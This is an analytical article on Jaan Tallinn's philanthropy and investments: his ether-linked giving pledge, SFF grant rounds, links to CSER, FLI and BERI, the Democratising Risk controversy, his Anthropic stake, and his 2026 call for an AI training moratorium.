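In *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn promised that each year from 2020 to 2024 he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The minimum therefore rose and fell with ether's price, which changes a lot. Using the lowest price made the promise easier to keep, because selling 20,000 ether at any point in the year would raise at least the amount due.

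In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, which made his pledge about $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which made the pledge $42 million, and he gave $51 million. That year he also spent $2 million on administration and software for philanthropy, which he did not count towards the pledge.

Tallinn measures his giving in "endpoint grants", his term for money that reaches the organisation doing the work. A donation to BERI that BERI passes on to a university group therefore counts once, when the group receives it. But his 2021 figure included $1.9 million for organisations that give grants themselves, and he acknowledged that some of it perhaps should not have counted. Without the $1.9 million, he would still have been well above his commitment.

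### How much of it goes through SFF

SFF's totals overlap heavily with Tallinn's own, so adding them together would greatly exaggerate his giving. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* includes a copy of SFF's homepage from February 2026, which lists a total of $41 million for 2024, up from $2 million in 2019. Most of that $41 million is also part of the $51 million Tallinn reported for 2024.

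He also delegated less of the 2024 money than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's reputation for the S-process might suggest. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, that year's two S-process rounds came to about $24 million. The listed grants from its Initiative Committee, a small group that includes Tallinn and makes grants without waiting for applications, add up to more than $16 million. The committee's largest grant that year was $4 million for work on safe AI at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

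For 2025, SFF had expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million, and Tallinn had pledged at least $10 million. The advisers recommended $34.3 million, all of it from him. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, so the amount he pays depends on how much the recipients raise.

The main round of 2026 was far larger, at $63.6 million, but Tallinn was no longer the only donor. The grants on SFF's list come to roughly $34 million from Tallinn, including matching pledges, and $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn's total was about the same as the year before, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

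Much of this money goes to the United States. When a reader asked about this, Tallinn (2025) replied that America offered more options for both giving and investing, and that his own history also played a part. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everybody who knew about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at FHI in Oxford, and he found his collaborators there. He had worked with them for several years before CSER existed.

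## How his network connected the centre to other organisations

TIME magazine put Tallinn on its 2026 list of influential philanthropists. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, the magazine highlighted his part in founding and funding both CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning and grant-making body. The two have worked together, and CSER has worked with other groups he supports. But sharing a founder or donor doesn't mean that organisations cooperate, and when they do, the donor may not have been involved.

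### The Future of Life Institute

Tallinn co-founded FLI in 2014 and sits on its board. Two of the other founders, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, had earlier set up FQXi, whose Copenhagen conference brought Tallinn and Price together. Tegmark became an adviser to CSER, and Rees became an adviser to FLI.

The two organisations would probably have been connected even without Tallinn. Rees wrote a cosmology paper with Tegmark and Aguirre that was published in 2006, five years before Tallinn and Price shared their taxi.

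Their connection led to joint work on FLI's January 2015 conference, and then to funding. The largest grant in FLI's first round, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for an AI policy centre that Oxford and Cambridge would share. Tallinn deserves some credit for this because he had helped to create FLI, but most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Bostrom led the application.

FLI has since become far richer than CSER. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Tallinn's documented gifts to it are tiny by comparison, so any influence he has there now comes mainly from his board seat.

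### Other boards, and help with practical matters

In December 2023 Tallinn was on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to his biography for the Singapore Conference on AI. This San Francisco nonprofit is best known for its one-sentence statement, published that May, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was also on the Board of Sponsors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock. These positions gave him more places to make his case, but neither seems to have brought CSER staff, money or a major joint project.

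CSER has much closer ties to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the AI centre that grew out of it. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, funded the new centre with a £10 million grant. Price was the centre's first academic director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for both centres. Tallinn has a page on the Leverhulme Centre's website, but his biography there doesn't mention a job at the centre. He contributed indirectly. His first donation helped pay Ó hÉigeartaigh while CSER was getting started, and without CSER there might have been no team in Cambridge to bid for the Leverhulme money.

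CSER's early ties to FHI came from Price's approach to the Oxford institute, and Tallinn doesn't appear to have arranged them.

Help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is easier to trace to Tallinn. University hiring and purchasing procedures can take months. BERI is an independent charity, so it can hire a research assistant on contract, buy equipment or pay an editor much faster, while the researchers remain university employees. Tallinn's two grants to BERI for its work with CSER paid for this kind of help. They were enough to save researchers a good deal of trouble, though hardly large enough to change what they studied.

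### A joint report on malicious uses of AI

In February 2018, researchers from FHI, CSER and a dozen other institutions published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the best-known reports CSER has contributed to. Tallinn had funded both FHI and CSER, so the report is a good test of how much his funding explains CSER's links to other organisations.

The report covered how criminals, governments and terrorists might use AI over the following five years or so, and divided the dangers into digital, physical and political security. In digital security, for example, software could write a convincing fraudulent email for each victim, a job that previously took a person some time. In physical security, attackers could use drones that found their own targets. In political security, governments could analyse surveillance data on a scale that no police force could manage by hand,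 and propagandists could fake videos. The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that the researchers think about misuse before they published.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led its 26 authors, who included three of Avin's CSER colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh among them. Others came from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Tallinn was not an author.

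Tallinn made the report somewhat more likely by helping to keep FHI and CSER going and by co-founding FLI, but his money was probably not the main cause. Many of the authors worked outside the groups he funded, and the report dealt with people misusing AI in the near future. It left almost entirely aside the danger he feared most, loss of control to superintelligence. The acknowledgements mention a grant from FLI, but Musk had supplied most of FLI's grant money in those years. The researchers seem to have chosen the subject and the partners themselves.

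Dario Amodei was one of the OpenAI authors. Three years later he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. That investment came too late to have affected the 2018 report, although it connects Tallinn to the report indirectly, through Amodei.

### Cremer and Kemp's complaint about funders

A donor can also affect research without asking for anything, if researchers avoid conclusions they think would annoy the donor. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER raised this worry when they published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021.

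Their paper argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combined three ideas. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, which makes a huge future population extremely valuable. Strong longtermism holds that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most. Someone who accepts all three could consider it an existential catastrophe if humanity lived comfortably on Earth for a million years but never settled the stars, because most of the possible value would be lost.

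Cremer and Kemp objected that very few people hold these views, so a small group who do should not decide for everyone which risks count. They wanted researchers to separate the question of how humanity might die out from how bad that would be. They also wanted a more varied field and more democratic decisions about risk.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that when the two authors circulated drafts, some colleagues helped, but others, including senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear that the paper would offend important funders. The two said that they had lost friends and collaborators over the dispute, and that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

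Some readers replied that funders in the movement had often paid for criticism of it, and that reviewers might have opposed the paper because they thought it was weak. Cremer and Kemp did not name the reviewers, so outsiders can't easily tell why they opposed it. But researchers who believe funders would punish them for criticism may keep quiet, even if no funder would.

*The Precipice* (2020) offers a better reply to the paper's main argument. In it, the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at FHI, had argued that people can care about extinction because of what they owe to those alive today, or to the past generations who built what would be lost. Neither reason depends on total utilitarianism. This weakens the claim that the field rests on one unusual philosophy, but it does not show that the field's researchers or donors are a varied group.

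Cremer and Kemp were not accusing Tallinn. The funder they gave as an example was Open Philanthropy, which distributed Dustin Moskovitz's money and is now called Coefficient Giving. Tallinn's listed grants to CSER stop in the year the paper came out, but there is no evidence that the two are connected. He later funded the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which Ó hÉigeartaigh leads at the same university. Kemp also kept his ties to CSER, and was lead author on *Climate Endgame*, a widely discussed 2022 paper about the worst possible outcomes of climate change.

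The general worry still applies to Tallinn because he funds so much of the field. Delegating decisions through SFF reduces it, since an applicant whose work annoys him can still get money if one adviser likes it. But he keeps the final say and publishes his priorities, so a small group that gets most of its budget from him has a reason to keep its work close to those priorities. CSER has much less reason to do so, since it seems to have relied mainly on other funders.

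### Investing in the companies he fears

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build the technology he warns about. He was an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors before Google bought it in 2014. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

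This reasoning depends on what would have happened without him. If a company is certain to raise $100 million and a worried investor supplies $20 million of it, indifferent investors supply $20 million less. The company grows no faster, and it has a shareholder who will ask about safety. But if the company could otherwise have raised only $80 million, the worried investor's money speeds up the race by paying for computers and researchers that the company would not have had.

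Anthropic in 2021 may well have been closer to the second case. It was a few months old and had nothing to sell, and several of Tallinn's fellow investors in the round, such as Moskovitz, were also worried about AI. But its founders had done important work at OpenAI, so they might have raised the money anyway. Later investors could more plausibly claim to be displacing somebody else, because so many people wanted shares, but each of them also had less influence. Investors are therefore likely to have the most influence in early rounds, when extra money is also most likely to speed up a company's work.

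Defenders of such investments can say that Anthropic's founders would have built powerful AI wherever they worked, and that it is better for a company that takes the danger seriously to be among the leaders. The objection is that another strong competitor pressures all the others to move faster, whatever its founders intended. Tallinn no longer defends the original plan. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in 2023, complaining that people who were worried in private avoided public steps that would address the problem. In March that year he had signed FLI's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

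His stake in Anthropic also creates a conflict of interest for his philanthropy. Moskovitz, the other main donor to SFF's 2026 round, has the same conflict. Some of the groups they fund evaluate AI companies or propose laws for them, and might hesitate to recommend something that would hurt Anthropic.

FLI is an awkward example of Tallinn tolerating work against his financial interests. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 gave Anthropic the best overall grade of the companies it assessed, while Tallinn, a major investor in Anthropic, sat on FLI's board. But the best grade was only a C+, a panel of outside experts did the grading, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. MIRI is stronger evidence, because he has given it millions of dollars and it wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, including at Anthropic.

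### The flotation and the call for a moratorium

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). The sale made Tallinn much richer. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), an article in an Estonian business newspaper, put his fortune at €15.5 billion, or about $17 billion. The newspaper's publisher had estimated it at €10.3 billion a few months earlier.

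Forbes has reportedly valued his Anthropic stake at about $18 billion. That is more than the newspaper's estimate of his entire fortune, so the two estimates must use different share prices or different guesses about how much he owns. The newspaper published its figure before trading began and noted that strong demand for the shares could push it higher.

Moskovitz was uneasy about his own gains. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article in which he said that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety". He had also written on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control.

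Tallinn went further in a December interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg, saying he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people kept AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He argued that AI's abilities were growing exponentially because AI was helping to build more AI, and said "that process needs to stop". He wanted a moratorium on training, with people still able to use existing models. He also praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, calling this a step in the right direction.

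On the podcast Manifold, he had said he feared that AI able to improve itself and build its own infrastructure would no longer need people. A ban on training would take effect before that point, while AI companies still depend on human workers, chip factories and power stations that a government can regulate.

The BBC also reported two common suspicions about warnings from the industry: that the largest developers want rules to protect their lead, and that frightening predictions are a way of advertising the product. The second doesn't fit Tallinn well, because he was giving the same warning in 2011, ten years before Anthropic existed. The first is slightly more plausible, because under his moratorium Anthropic could keep selling its current models while no rival trained a better one. But investors have paid for growth that depends on future models, so a moratorium would probably cost him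 a great deal of money. This is good evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right about the next few years.

Anthropic has not taken up his proposal. Two days before Dina's report appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a reply to a different idea. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits for the whole industry, based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan agreed that this measure was useful, but pointed out that it misses what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. A limit on text prediction alone would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be riskier. The complete stop Tallinn proposes would not require choosing a number, but governments would still have to decide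 which changes to an existing model count as training.

It is unclear what Tallinn will do with his new wealth. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Tallinn does not appear to have made a similar public promise about his stake. His ether pledge ended in 2024, and the grants he funded that year come to about 0.3 per cent of the Estonian newspaper's estimate of his fortune. Much of that fortune was hard to spend before the flotation, and early investors usually must wait some months to sell. But if he now expects disaster within a few years, he has even more reason to give the money away soon than he had in 2017.
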